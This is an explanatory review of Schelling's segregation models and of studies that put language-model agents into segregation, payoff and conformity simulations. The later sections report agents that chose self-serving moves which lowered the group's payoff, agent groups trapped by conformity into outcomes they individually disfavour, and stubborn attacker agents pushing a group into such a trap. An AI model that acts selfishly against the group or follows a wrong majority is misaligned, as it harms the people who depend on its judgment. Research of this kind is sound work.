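# Schelling's segregation model and collective outcomes among AI agents

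## Schelling's two models and what he found

Schelling's segregation model is a simple account of how groups of people can come to live apart without anyone planning it. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, developed it in the late 1960s with rows of symbols and with counters on a sheet of paper. He found that people who merely want to avoid being outnumbered by another group can sort themselves into almost separate areas. Social scientists have since used the model as a standard example of the gap between what individuals want and what they jointly produce, and some AI safety researchers have adopted it for the same reason. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems that behave acceptably individually can still take part in harmful group behavior, and cite Schelling's model as a precedent for their method.

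In Schelling's models, an agent is a resident who follows a fixed rule about when to stay and when to move, while in AI it is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A language-model agent makes its decisions with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, which works from a text description of the agent's situation. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) combines the two traditions, using Schelling's board as a controlled setting in which to add language-model abilities to an otherwise ordinary simulation. An agent is individually aligned if it behaves as its developers or users want when they test it alone. An emergent outcome is a pattern of the whole group that arises from interaction and that no member needs to intend.

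### Origins

For a class he taught at Harvard, Schelling wanted readings on how individual decisions add up to collective results. He found little that connected the two, so he wrote some theory himself. He set it out in *Models of Segregation* (1969), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and used the same title that year for a six-page article in the *American Economic Review*. The fullest journal version is *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Many readers know only the shortened account in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, and he later complained that they had therefore missed some of his more interesting results.

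James Sakoda moved two groups of counters around a checkerboard before Schelling did. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, traces the idea to Sakoda, whose 1949 dissertation at Berkeley grew out of a wartime study of the removal and resettlement of Japanese Americans. Sakoda published a computerized version in 1971 in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, and Schelling's paper came out in the second. In Sakoda's model, each piece is assigned a positive, neutral or negative attitude towards its own group and towards the other one. It moves to the nearby square with the best score, which takes into account every piece on the board but gives distant ones less weight. The model produces several patterns, including segregation, and Hegselmann shows that Schelling's model is, in a qualified sense, a special case of it.

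Google Scholar lists two citations of Sakoda's article in its first ten years. Hegselmann attributes this partly to the fact that Sakoda's calculations required a computer, which few social scientists could then program, whereas anyone with a handful of coins could try Schelling's version in ten minutes. Schelling was also well known as a nuclear strategist, and he kept republishing his model for new audiences.

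### Seventy people on a line

Schelling built two quite different models. In the spatial proximity model, each resident's neighborhood is the set of places around wherever that resident happens to be, so no two neighborhoods are quite the same. Schelling's simplest case is a row of 70 people, 35 "stars" and 35 "zeros", in an order he took from a table of random digits. Everyone counts the four nearest people on either side as neighbors and wants at least half of those eight to be of their own kind. The smallest share of like neighbors with which an agent is content to stay is its threshold, so the threshold here is one-half. (People near the ends have fewer neighbors and apply the same rule to those they have.)

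At the start, Schelling counts 26 discontented people: 12 stars and 14 zeros. His 1969 article gives 24 for the same row, but a recount confirms the later figure of 26. The discontented take turns from left to right. Each moves to the nearest point where half their neighbors will be like them, squeezing in between two others. Anyone who has become content before their turn stays put, and anyone newly discontented waits for the next round. Nobody anticipates the others' moves.

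The first to move is the star in second place, which has one star among its five neighbors. It passes six people and stops where four of its eight neighbors are stars. Its arrival also satisfies the star originally in twelfth place, which had three stars among its eight neighbors, by pushing a zero out of that star's range and becoming its fourth star neighbor. Moves can just as easily make people dissatisfied, since a star that arrives among zeros, or a zero that leaves them, lowers the share of zeros for those who remain. A person who moves changes both the old neighborhood and the new one, and either change may induce others to move, which Hayes (2013) calls the heart of the model in *The Math of Segregation*.

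After the first round, eight people are newly discontented. They move, and then everyone is content. The row now consists of six clusters averaging about 12 people. Summed over everyone in the row, 440 of 540 neighbors, or 81.5 percent, are alike. The six clusters have five boundaries, and only the four people on each side of a boundary have unlike neighbors, so 40 people have at least one unlike neighbor and 30 have none.

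The residents' demands didn't require this outcome. A row of alternating stars and zeros would have satisfied everybody, and so would alternating clusters of five. The rules of movement don't produce these patterns because each newcomer makes a place more attractive to its own kind and less attractive to the other, so a cluster that is already large enough to satisfy its members keeps growing. Other random rows gave Schelling between five and eight clusters, and changing the order of moves made little difference. Shrinking the neighborhood to three people on either side reduced the typical cluster to seven or eight members.

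Schelling also tried limiting how far people could travel. When one group makes up only a tenth or a fifth of the row, few places happen to have four of its members among eight neighbors. If everyone can move any distance, the minority converges on those few places and forms very large clusters. Schelling instead capped the distance and had people who could not reach a place with four like neighbors go to the nearest one with three. Such places are more common. People stop at them, others join, and the clusters grow until they more than meet the original demand for four. The minority ends up in more and smaller clusters, and everyone is satisfied after a shorter journey than with unlimited travel, as if the residents had made an agreement that they actually had no means of making.

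### The checkerboard

The version people now usually call "the Schelling model" is two-dimensional. Schelling scattered 138 counters at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and left the other 70 squares empty so that residents could move. A resident's neighborhood is the eight surrounding squares, and only the occupied ones count. Discontented residents move to the nearest vacant square that meets their demand.

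With the threshold at one-half, 43 of the 138 residents were discontented at first. On average, 53 percent of a zero's neighbors were zeros and 46 percent of a star's neighbors were stars, about what chance would produce. Schelling then moved the discontented, working outwards from the center, until no one wanted to move. By then, five-sixths of the zeros' neighbors were zeros and four-fifths of the stars' neighbors were stars. The number of residents with no unlike neighbor had risen from 13 to 54. When he started from the same board but worked from the upper left corner, the result was even more segregated, and two-thirds of the residents had no unlike neighbor. The order of moves affected the details considerably, but both boards ended up clearly segregated.

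The amount of segregation depends heavily on the threshold. With equal numbers of the two groups, Schelling found the result "slight" when people wanted about one-third of their neighbors to be like themselves and "striking" when they wanted one-half. At thresholds of one-half and above, like neighbors outnumbered unlike ones by at least four to one. At about one-third, the ratio stayed below 1.5 to one, so fewer than 60 percent of neighbors were alike, compared with about 50 percent under random placement.

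The climb between those two values is steep because several effects compound. A higher threshold makes more people discontented at the start. Each of them then looks for a spot with more of their own kind, so their arrival gives more people an additional like neighbor. Each move is also more likely to upset someone who had been content, because people now require more like neighbors.

Popular retellings tend to describe Schelling's results imprecisely. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, reports that a preference for only 30 percent similar neighbors is enough to produce segregation. That may hold for the version it describes, since later programmers changed the rules of movement, but Schelling did not see this on his own boards. Readers can also easily forget the starting point. If they hear that residents who want a third of their neighbors to be like them end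 up with well over half, they will attribute that whole share to the residents' preferences, although most of it was there before anyone moved.

A low threshold produces more segregation when one group outnumbers the other. When there were twice as many stars as zeros, a demand that about one-third of neighbors be alike was enough to raise the zeros' ratio of like to unlike neighbors from 1:2 to 2:1. Few squares suit the smaller group at first, so nearly all its members move, and they move to the same places.

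Schelling also modeled residents who wanted integration, by setting both an upper and a lower limit on neighbors like themselves. The boards took many more moves to settle, and some residents could not be satisfied. The patterns were no more random than the segregated ones, with the minority spread out in lines so that the majority could share them as neighbors. He offered all of his findings as hypotheses. He worked "by hand and eye", with no strict order of moves, and said his samples were too small for serious generalization.

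### One area with fixed borders

The bounded-neighborhood model replaces the map with a single area that has an agreed border. Everyone would rather be in the area than elsewhere, and everyone inside reacts to the same overall mix. The area could also represent a club, a school or an occupation. People differ in the mix they will tolerate, and the least tolerant leave first.

Suppose that 100 white residents might live there, and line them up from the most tolerant to the least. The most tolerant accepts up to R blacks for every white. The least tolerant accepts none, and tolerance falls in a straight line in between, so the person at place W in the line accepts a ratio of R × (1 − W/100). If the W most tolerant whites are present, the number of blacks whom all of them will tolerate is that ratio multiplied by their own number:

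B = R × W × (1 − W/100)

With R = 2, 50 whites tolerate 50 blacks, but 90 whites tolerate only 18. The curve rises and then falls because each additional white is less tolerant than those already there. Schelling gave the blacks the same spread of tolerance but made their number half as large, so B blacks tolerate 2 × B × (1 − B/50) whites.

Now suppose the 25 most tolerant members of each group live in the area. The whites would accept up to 37 blacks and the blacks would accept exactly 25 whites, so all 50 are content. But another 25 whites outside the area would also be happy to live there at a ratio of one to one. If just five of them move in, there are 1.2 whites for every black, which only 20 of the 25 blacks accept. After the other five leave, the ratio is 1.5, which only 12 accept. After eight more leave, it is 2.5, which is more than even the most tolerant black will accept. The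 area becomes all white, though nobody in this sequence wanted that and the five newcomers liked the mix they found.

From other starting points the area can become all black. All-white and all-black areas are the only stable equilibria, meaning that no agent changes its choice and the system returns to the same state after a small disturbance. *Residential Segregation* (2009), a chapter of course notes that restates Schelling's diagrams as equations, finds one mixture at which the flows in and out balance, about 22 whites and 34 blacks, but any small disturbance leads away from it. The notes also show that one resident can change the outcome. An area that starts with five whites and eight blacks ends all black, but with seven blacks instead of eight it ends all white.

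Greater tolerance can make a mixture stable. Let R = 5, with 100 people in each group. The 80 most tolerant whites now accept 80 blacks, and the 80 most tolerant blacks accept 80 whites. The next white accepts only 0.95 blacks per white and so stays out. If a few people leave, the ratio becomes acceptable to some of those outside, and they come in. A mix of 80 and 80 is therefore stable. All-white and all-black areas are also stable, and an all-white area will not reach the mixture unless more than a quarter of the blacks enter together. With equal numbers and straight-line tolerance, Schelling found no stable mixture until R reaches 3.

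In this model, a more tolerant population isn't always a more mixed one. If R stays at 5 but the number of blacks falls to 50, the stable mixture disappears, because so many whites are willing to enter that they swamp the blacks. Schelling showed that capping the number of whites in the area at 50 restores a stable mixture, with 36 blacks. He pointed out that making the other 50 whites unable to tolerate any blacks would have exactly the same effect, because they would stay out either way.

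The right cap depends on the case. In the earlier example with R = 2, both groups would need a limit, not only whites. A limit on the total number of residents lets the mix drift with ordinary turnover until it leaves the range that both groups accept. A limit on the ratio works only for some distributions of tolerance.

### Tipping

Schelling used the second model to study "neighborhood tipping", an existing term for what happens when so many members of a new minority move into an area that the earlier residents begin to leave. More generally, tipping is a self-reinforcing shift to a different stable state once the mix passes a critical point. Commentators of the time often put that point at about 20 percent black, because they thought most white Americans would accept no more.

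Schelling found in his model that there need not be an important break at 20 percent, even if that is the typical limit. The process begins with the least tolerant residents, whose departure changes the mix for the next least tolerant. Whether it continues depends on the whole spread of limits, how many newcomers are willing to be a small minority, and how fast houses come up for sale.

Expectations can bring the tipping point forward. Schelling cites a study of a neighborhood of about 700 houses in which the sale of the third house to a black family convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. A year later black families had bought 40 houses, and within another two years they made up more than half of the neighborhood. If white residents leave because they foresee the change, the departures begin once enough black families have arrived to create that belief, which may be far fewer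 than anyone would mind. Schelling adds that people have reason to leave early only if they would lose something by waiting, such as part of their house's value. His formal model does not include this foresight.

### What Schelling left out

Schelling's "ultimate concern" was segregation by color in the United States, and he was explicit that his models cover only one source of it, individual choice. They omit organized discrimination, legal or illegal, and the economic process that separates rich from poor and, because income and color are correlated, white from black. Schelling did not claim that individual choice mattered more than either of these, and said it might rank third on grounds of civil rights and social equity. He also doubted that the three could be cleanly separated, because habit or fear of sanctions can look like free choice.

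*The Schelling Model* (2012), a page in an online research notebook, praises the model's beauty but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America actually arose. That goes further than Schelling did, and further than the model itself could establish. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) is more careful. It says the model shows that segregation could result from preferences alone, which is not evidence that it does in real cities. Testing that requires data on where people live and what they want, which later researchers have looked for.

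Schelling also warned that people's motives usually cannot be inferred from an aggregate result. On one of his boards, residents wanted three of the eight squares around them to hold people like themselves and did not care who occupied the other five. They ended up with just over 75 percent like neighbors, and 38 percent of them had no unlike neighbors. The finished board looks much like the one made by people who refused to be in a minority. The bounded-neighborhood model has the same ambiguity. A person's limit may mark the point at which dislike of the other group takes over, or the point at which someone who prefers a mixed area finds it too lopsided, and the curves and outcomes are the same in both cases.

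## How the result changes with preferences and decision rules

Later researchers changed parts of Schelling's decision rule one at a time, and some small changes matter a great deal.

### Residents who make mistakes

People sometimes move to a place that suits them less. Zhang (2004), in *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation*, proved how such moves affect a city in the long run, using a method that Peyton Young had applied to a circle of residents in 1998. In Zhang's city, white residents mildly prefer white neighbors, black residents don't care about their neighbors' race, and rents rise with the number of occupied homes nearby. The model repeatedly picks two locations at random, and whoever lives there may move or swap. They are likely to do so if they gain by it, and there is a small chance they will even if they lose.

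The proof relies on the fact that when a resident moves, the neighbors' combined score changes by the same amount as the mover's. Suppose a white resident gains one point for each white neighbor and loses one for each black neighbor, while a black resident loses one for every neighbor of either color because of the rent. A white resident moves from a home with two white and five black neighbors to a vacant one with five white and two black. The mover's score rises by six, from −3 to 3. At the old home, two white residents each lose a point and five black residents each gain one, for a net gain of three. At the new home, five white residents each gain a point and two black residents each lose one, for another net gain of three. The neighbors' combined score therefore also rises by six.

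Each move in the model changes the city's total score by twice the mover's gain or loss. The total therefore rises when people move to homes they prefer and falls only when they move by mistake. If mistakes are rare, the city eventually spends almost all its time in the arrangements with the highest total. When few homes are vacant, white residents cluster together in these arrangements.

A slight preference on one side is therefore enough for segregation. But Zhang points out that segregation is also the best outcome by the residents' own scores in this setup, so the theorem is not an example of people jointly producing something they dislike. Residents also segregated in his simulations with less regular preferences, where segregation was not the best outcome, but he found such models too messy to analyze. The theorem predicts segregation in the long run but doesn't specify how long that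 takes.

### Why clusters stop growing

*An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (Brandt, Immorlica, Kamath and Kleinberg, 2012) returns to residents who make no mistakes, and joins the ends of Schelling's line into a ring. Each resident considers their own place and the *w* places on either side, and wants at least half of the total to be of their own kind. Pairs of discontented residents of opposite kinds, picked at random, swap places. The paper proves that this process almost always freezes, with most people in clusters whose length is at least of the order of *w* and at most of the order of *w*². These bounds don't depend on the size of the city, so a ring ten times as long ends up with about ten times as many clusters of similar length.

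This happens because a run of *w* + 1 like residents can never break up. With *w* = 4, for example, each star in a row of five has all five among the nine places it counts, so it is in the majority whatever anyone else does. These runs, known as firewalls, form all around the ring, and a cluster can only grow until it meets a firewall of the other kind. In one of Hayes's examples, 120 residents with *w* = 4 go from 60 clusters to 8 and then stop.

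Young's circle ends very differently, with each group filling one half, as Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2015) recount in *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals*. His residents occasionally move against their own interest, so no arrangement is completely fixed. These occasional moves can produce far more segregation than strictly following the rule.

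Somewhat more tolerant residents can form larger clusters. In *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* (2013), Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye analyzed other thresholds on the ring. Below about 0.353, nearly everyone is content from the start and little changes. Between that value and one-half, clusters are longer than at one-half. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018) describes their length as growing exponentially with *w*, rather than polynomially as it does at one-half. Kleinberg's explanation, which Hayes reports, is that at one-half small clusters form first and block one another. A lower threshold produces fewer of these barriers, so each cluster has more room to grow. Above one-half, the two groups separate completely.

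Immorlica and colleagues proved that clusters also grow exponentially on a two-dimensional grid when the threshold is just under one-half. These results all concern large neighborhoods, so they don't contradict Schelling's finding that a threshold of one-half produced much more segregation than one-third on small boards.

### How residents search and what satisfies them

In *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025), Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues simulated 54 combinations of rules on a large grid. In 14 of them, the city stays mixed at low thresholds and segregates above a certain point, as Schelling described. In another 20, segregation disappears again at high thresholds, and in 10 it never appears. In the remaining 10, the outcome depends on how far residents search.

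How far residents move matters because each move upsets people at the new address. With neighborhoods that have a radius of ten squares, segregation sets in at a threshold of about 0.45 if residents take the nearest acceptable place, which keeps the disturbance local, and at about 0.35 if they search the whole board at random. With Schelling's own eight-square neighborhood and nearest-place rule, the threshold is about 0.3, slightly lower than his hand-run boards suggested.

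Very demanding residents often fail to segregate because a randomly mixed city has hardly any places with, say, 80 percent like neighbors. Residents stay where they are if they insist on such a place, or keep moving forever if they will take any vacancy. Hayes saw the second case in his simulations, where thresholds above about three-quarters led to "integration that everyone hates". When Boke and colleagues let satisfaction rise steadily up to the threshold and had residents accept any improvement, cities segregated at high thresholds too.

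Bruch and Mare claimed in 2006 that Schelling's effect weakens if people respond smoothly to the mix around them instead of reacting at a sharp threshold. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy disputed this in 2009. The simulations by Boke and colleagues also count against Bruch and Mare's claim, but they are limited evidence because the simulated residents stop caring about the mix once they reach the threshold and never accept a worse place. Real people may keep caring past the threshold and may sometimes accept a worse place.

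Pancs and Vriend showed in 2007 that even residents who like an even mix best can end up segregated. This could happen if they would also rather be in the majority than in the minority. Someone with four like neighbors out of eight is left with three if one of those four is replaced by a member of the other group. That person then moves towards their own group, which can leave others in the minority too. Once solid clusters have formed, nobody can restore the mix alone, because the first to cross over would be heavily outnumbered.

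### Evidence from real cities

In 2008, Card, Mas and Rothstein found tipping in US census data. White population growth dropped sharply in neighborhoods whose minority share was just above a certain value, which differed from city to city (as reported by Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026, in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*). This variation fits Schelling's doubts about a universal tipping point of 20 percent but, like any aggregate result, the finding doesn't show why people left. Hayes describes a study of Chicago census records in which Möbius and Rosenblat found that people respond most to their immediate surroundings, perhaps within only 150 meters. This supports the use of small neighborhoods in the spatial proximity model.

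The model also can't reproduce some of the ways that cities change, because a fully sorted map never changes again. Hayes grew up in an all-white suburb of Philadelphia, across a creek from an almost entirely black neighborhood. By 2010, the area around his old home was two-thirds African-American, while the neighborhood across the creek was 1 percent white. *SocioVerse2* (2026) simulates Chicago with 19,235 weighted language-model agents built from census data. It lists other things the model omits, including irregular geography, groups with unequal preferences, and the weight that households give to schools, safety, transit and cost.

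Researchers therefore dispute how much the model explains. In his notebook page *The Schelling Model*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi denies that the process Schelling modeled played any part in the origins of American segregation. Zhang, who is much more favorable to this kind of model, concedes part of the point. He writes that in the first half of the twentieth century, whites kept black people out with discriminatory prices, restrictive covenants and more hostile actions, and he doesn't expect his theorem to hold under those conditions. He applies it to the decades after the Fair Housing Act banned discrimination in the housing market.

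Others defend the model as a counterexample. It shows that a city can be sharply divided even if its residents are not strongly intolerant, contrary to what many people would infer. Schelling wrote in his 1978 book that such an exercise can at least disprove a few notions that rest on equally simple reasoning. Shalizi could accept this defense, because it is a claim about logic, not history. But the counterexample is of much interest only if its preferences are believable and the result holds up under small changes in the rules. The result survives in at least 34 of the 54 versions that Boke and colleagues tested.

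### Language models as advisers

Since 2024, researchers have also replaced the fixed rule with a language model. The model's role affects what they can learn. In *Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models*, Cheng, Qu and colleagues (2025) used models as advisers. They described a resident and the resident's neighbors to five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-72B, all now well behind the frontier) and asked them to rate how likely the resident was to move or stay. The two groups were young and old, male and female, white and black, libertarian and authoritarian, or theist and atheist. They asked each question ten times and used the average ratings as thresholds on a 20 × 20 grid with 180 residents of each group.

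All five models produced similar results. Segregation was measured as the rise in the share of like neighbors, divided by the distance still left to a maximum of 0.9. Average scores ranged from 0.269 for Claude to 0.284 for Gemini. Cheng and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 27 percent and the outcome as a "highly segregated society". But the share started at 51 percent, and by their formula a score of 0.28 means it ended at about 60 percent, compared with about 80 percent on Schelling's boards at a threshold of one-half. If they mean a rise of 27 percentage points, the final share would be 78 percent, but the formula doesn't measure that.

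They also compared these scores with a test of bias. GPT-4 scored 90 percent on the questions about race and GPT-3.5 scored 41 percent, yet GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led to almost the same amount of segregation. They conclude that removing bias from a model may not prevent segregation among people who follow its advice. That may be true, but it is hard to tell from this design because the prompt told the models to consider only group membership, so even an unbiased model had no other basis for its ratings. Once the ratings had become fixed thresholds, the language models played no further part, and the rest of the simulation was Schelling's model, which produces segregation for any threshold in the right range.

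The paper claims that society tips into segregation when more than 40 percent of people follow GPT-4o's advice. In this test, everyone else chose at random whether to move. Random moves keep mixing the groups, so replacing random movers with people who follow almost any steady preference for their own group would increase segregation. Isolating the effect of AI advice would require comparing people who follow it with people who act on their own preferences.

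### Language models playing residents

Liu and colleagues had language models act as the residents of a simulated block of 32 homes in mid-century America, 30 percent of them black households. In each of twenty half-year periods, every household chose one of eleven actions, such as talking to a neighbor or moving out. They added a single sentence to every household's description and compared the result with an otherwise identical run without it, using four models and several phrasings.

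| Sentence added | White households leaving per period | Black households leaving per period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Would rather not live where most neighbors are not their own kind | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Would rather not live beside families unlike themselves | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Wants its children to grow up among different kinds of people | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The second row is close to Schelling's rule, and departures rose as expected. But white households left at more than twice the rate of black households, even though black households were the minority at the start. Some white households may have become a minority later, as others left, but white households also left more often when no sentence was added. The models seem to have drawn on what they had learned about white families in that period, not only on the added sentence. That is a problem for using such simulations as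 evidence about real families, because a model trained on accounts of white flight may be repeating them. Liu and colleagues recommend using the method to screen explanations before testing them on human data.

*Social Context Matters* reports even larger effects of this kind. Fifty agents, all run by a version of Qwen2.5, lived on a 15 × 15 grid. The share of like neighbors reached 93 percent when the groups were liberals and conservatives, 82 percent for white and black families, 68 percent for plain red and blue teams, and 54 percent for high and low incomes. The paper attributes the differences to the social meaning of the groups, but the prompts differed in more than the group names. The prompt about race told agents to consider whether they would feel welcome, and the one about politics mentioned shared values and neighbors with different worldviews. The prompt for red and blue teams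 had no such hints. The paper also reports an impossible figure for the political version, an average of 61.6 agents with no unlike neighbor, when there were only 50 agents.

Small choices of wording can change the result of any simulation like this. When Liu and colleagues let households pick as many or as few actions as they liked, the households spent their time on conversation and routine, and a household decided to move in only one of six runs. When households had to pick exactly one action, at least one moved in each of the six runs. In a separate game about contributing to a common fund, different phrasings of the same motive pushed the outcome in opposite directions, and moving a sentence within the prompt could change its effect. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) found that even extra whitespace changed the results of simulations of how opinions spread.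 They did not test Schelling's model, but nothing about it suggests that its results would be unaffected by such changes.

One way around this is to give the language model less to do. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, a single agent used a model only to judge which neighbors were similar to it, from remarks such as "Sky is beautiful", and the ordinary rule then determined whether it moved. The two smallest versions of Qwen3.5 made errors or got stuck, while the two larger ones passed every check. The proportion of contented agents then followed the same path as in the standard model, although the simulations took 8,917 seconds instead of 2. This shows that a capable model can carry out one step of Schelling's rule, but it is little evidence of how a city full of such agents would behave, since one agent among roughly 320 could hardly have changed the average.

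### Language models acting for themselves

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, come closest to studying AI systems as such. Their stated aim is to understand a society of language models, not to imitate a human one, and their agents have no race, income or politics. They placed 225 agents in nine blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's payoff depends only on how full its block is. It rises to 1 when the block is half full and then falls more slowly, so a block somewhat over half full gives a higher payoff than one equally far under. The agents aren't divided into groups, so the experiment can't test for segregation. It does share with Schelling's model the gap between individual choices and their joint result.

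The best arrangement is 25 agents in every block, which gives everyone a payoff of 1. If one block has 24 agents, who get 0.96 each, and another has 25, an agent who moves from the first to the second gains 0.02. But the 23 left behind drop to 0.92 and the 25 already in the other block drop to 0.98, so the total payoff falls by 1.40. If agents keep making such moves, the emptier blocks lose their residents. The final figures for OpenAI's o3-mini are consistent with a city that has one empty block, one block with two agents, and seven blocks with 31 or 32. Nearly everyone there gets about 0.86, and no agent can fix this alone, because the first to move into the empty block would get 0.04.

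Li and colleagues divide the final total payoff by the highest possible total. The basic prompt states that other residents are also deciding where to live, while a more strategic prompt instructs agents to consider how their moves will affect other agents' decisions. In some runs, agents can also post messages on a shared board and "like" one another's messages.

| Model | Basic prompt | Basic prompt with message board | Strategic prompt, no board |
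|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.856 | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| o3-mini | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.928 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper calls the first three models "adaptive egoists" and the others "altruistic optimizers", and treats these as built-in traits. The agents' explanations do differ. One o1-mini agent gained 0.02 but lowered the total by 1.44, and explained that it valued its personal satisfaction. A DeepSeek-R1 agent gave up 0.02 to raise the total by 1.40.

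But every prompt described both the collective and the personal payoff, and the basic and strategic prompts asked agents to consider both when explaining their choice, so the agents that served the group were not doing so unprompted. o1-mini's behavior is also less fixed than the label suggests, since the strategic prompt helped it as much as the message board did. Under that prompt, none of its moves counted as altruistic or selfish. It did better because its agents stopped making the moves that drain a block. The message board may have worked in a similar way, because the most popular message among the o1-mini agents urged everyone to stay where they were.

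## How language models influence one another in large groups

In other experiments, language-model agents stay in place but influence one another's choices. A group may settle on an opinion, a word or a way of cheating that its members would seldom choose alone. Researchers call this collective misalignment, but they use the term for different outcomes, some much more worrying than others.

### Following the majority

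*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of 50 agents that all run on the same model. Each agent supports one of two opinions, such as "gun control" or "gun rights". At each step, one agent picked at random gets a shuffled list of the other 49 with their current opinions, then chooses which opinion to support. It doesn't see its own earlier answers or any arguments. As in Schelling's bounded-neighborhood model, every agent reacts to the same overall mix. The paper covers nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, including a few harmless ones such as coffee and tea.

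The state of the group is *m*, the lead of the first opinion: the number of its supporters minus the number on the other side, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, 1 when everyone supports the first opinion and −1 when everyone supports the second. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion followed the same curve:

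P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S shape from −1 to 1. β measures conformity, an agent's tendency to choose what it sees most others choosing. If β is 0, the agent chooses either option with equal probability, and if β is high, even a narrow majority sways it. h measures individual bias, an agent's preference for one option regardless of what the majority chooses. An agent with a positive h leans towards the first opinion, and a lead of h for the second opinion cancels this bias.

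As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose that β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks its favored option 60% of the time. If 55% of the group has picked the other option, the agent is equally likely to pick either, so that majority shrinks. But if 70% has picked the other option, the agent joins them 77% of the time, and the majority grows. The threshold is just over 60%. If a large group starts above it, the group settles with about 97% of its members on that option, even though each of them modestly favors the alternative.

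The limits of this trap follow from the equation. An agent that picks the first opinion counts as +1 and one that picks the second as −1, so the average new choice is 2P(m) − 1, or tanh(β(m + h)). The group stops drifting when this equals the current lead:

m = tanh(β(m + h))

In the example, there are three solutions. Two are stable, with about 99% on the favored side or about 97% on the other, and the third is the tipping point between them. As h increases, the tipping point moves towards the unfavorable state, and the trap disappears when the two meet. On a graph, the S-curve on the right of the equation then just touches the straight line on the left, so their slopes are equal. The line has a slope of 1 and the curve has a slope of β(1 − m²) at any solution, which gives m = −s, where s = √(1 − 1/β). Putting that back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a group can still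 get stuck:

h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2, the trap disappears once h exceeds about 0.27. At that threshold, an agent in an evenly split group would pick its favored option 74% of the time. At β = 4, the threshold is about 0.54, and the agent would pick its favored option almost 99% of the time. Strong conformity can therefore trap a group even if its members seem nearly certain of their preference when the group is evenly split. If β is 1 or less, there is no trap.

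More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the trap region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini (which the paper calls ChatGPT). In one example, Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved towards the first. When 70% of agents started with the second, some runs moved towards the first and others towards the second. When 90% did, virtually all runs ended at the second. Gemma agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels had no trap, because they returned to renewable energy from every starting point. Llama 3.1 8B had no trap on the gender pair either. De Marzo and colleagues also started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavored side, using 20 random pairs for each model, and the formula correctly distinguished the groups that stayed there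 from those that recovered.

An attacker could push a group into the trap. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 Gemma agents discussing the gender pair, the group changed sides and stayed there after the stubborn agents left. Even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect when the topic was energy. The researchers report that fewer than 10% stubborn agents can be enough in some cases, but their formula requires about 28 for every 100 ordinary agents in the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1.

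De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it ends up on the opposite side from the one it reaches after an even start, as when a group that leans towards coffee settles on tea. They write that each agent would pass standard safety evaluations on its own, but they report no such evaluations, and they estimate h from the same prompts that list the group's opinions. Those prompts contain little besides two labels and everyone else's choices, so those choices may influence the agents more than they would if the agents had evidence or a task. Rewording the prompt preserved the shape of the curve but changed β and h, in some cases perhaps enough to move a pair into or out of the trap region.

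### Whether more capable models conform more

De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve. In each of the three model families they compared, the larger model had a higher β for most opinion pairs, although the difference was pronounced in only one family. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) used an earlier version of the equation, without h. It found that the pull of the majority weakened as groups grew, and that agreement became unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The 2026 experiments showed no such weakening in groups of up to 500.

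In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the test on six models and attributed the limit to the difficulty of reading a long list. GPT-4o recognized a strong majority in a list of any length but became worse at detecting a narrow one as the list grew. This decline disappeared when he also gave it the totals. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline even without the totals. If he is right, newer models can follow a majority in a group of any size, though they may not always do so.

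Other experiments suggest that capable models are harder to sway when they have something besides their peers' answers to rely on. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions with a correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. When the prompt assigned models to a meaningless "Group Blue", they followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.4% of the time and one from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

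Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents choose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. In some groups, each agent could see how many recommendations every song had already received. For all 13 models, when the most recommended songs also came first on the list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark were less susceptible to this influence. Reasoning models' choices differed from their independent judgments less than half as much as other models' choices did, and GPT-5's differed about as much as people's had in an earlier experiment with real songs.

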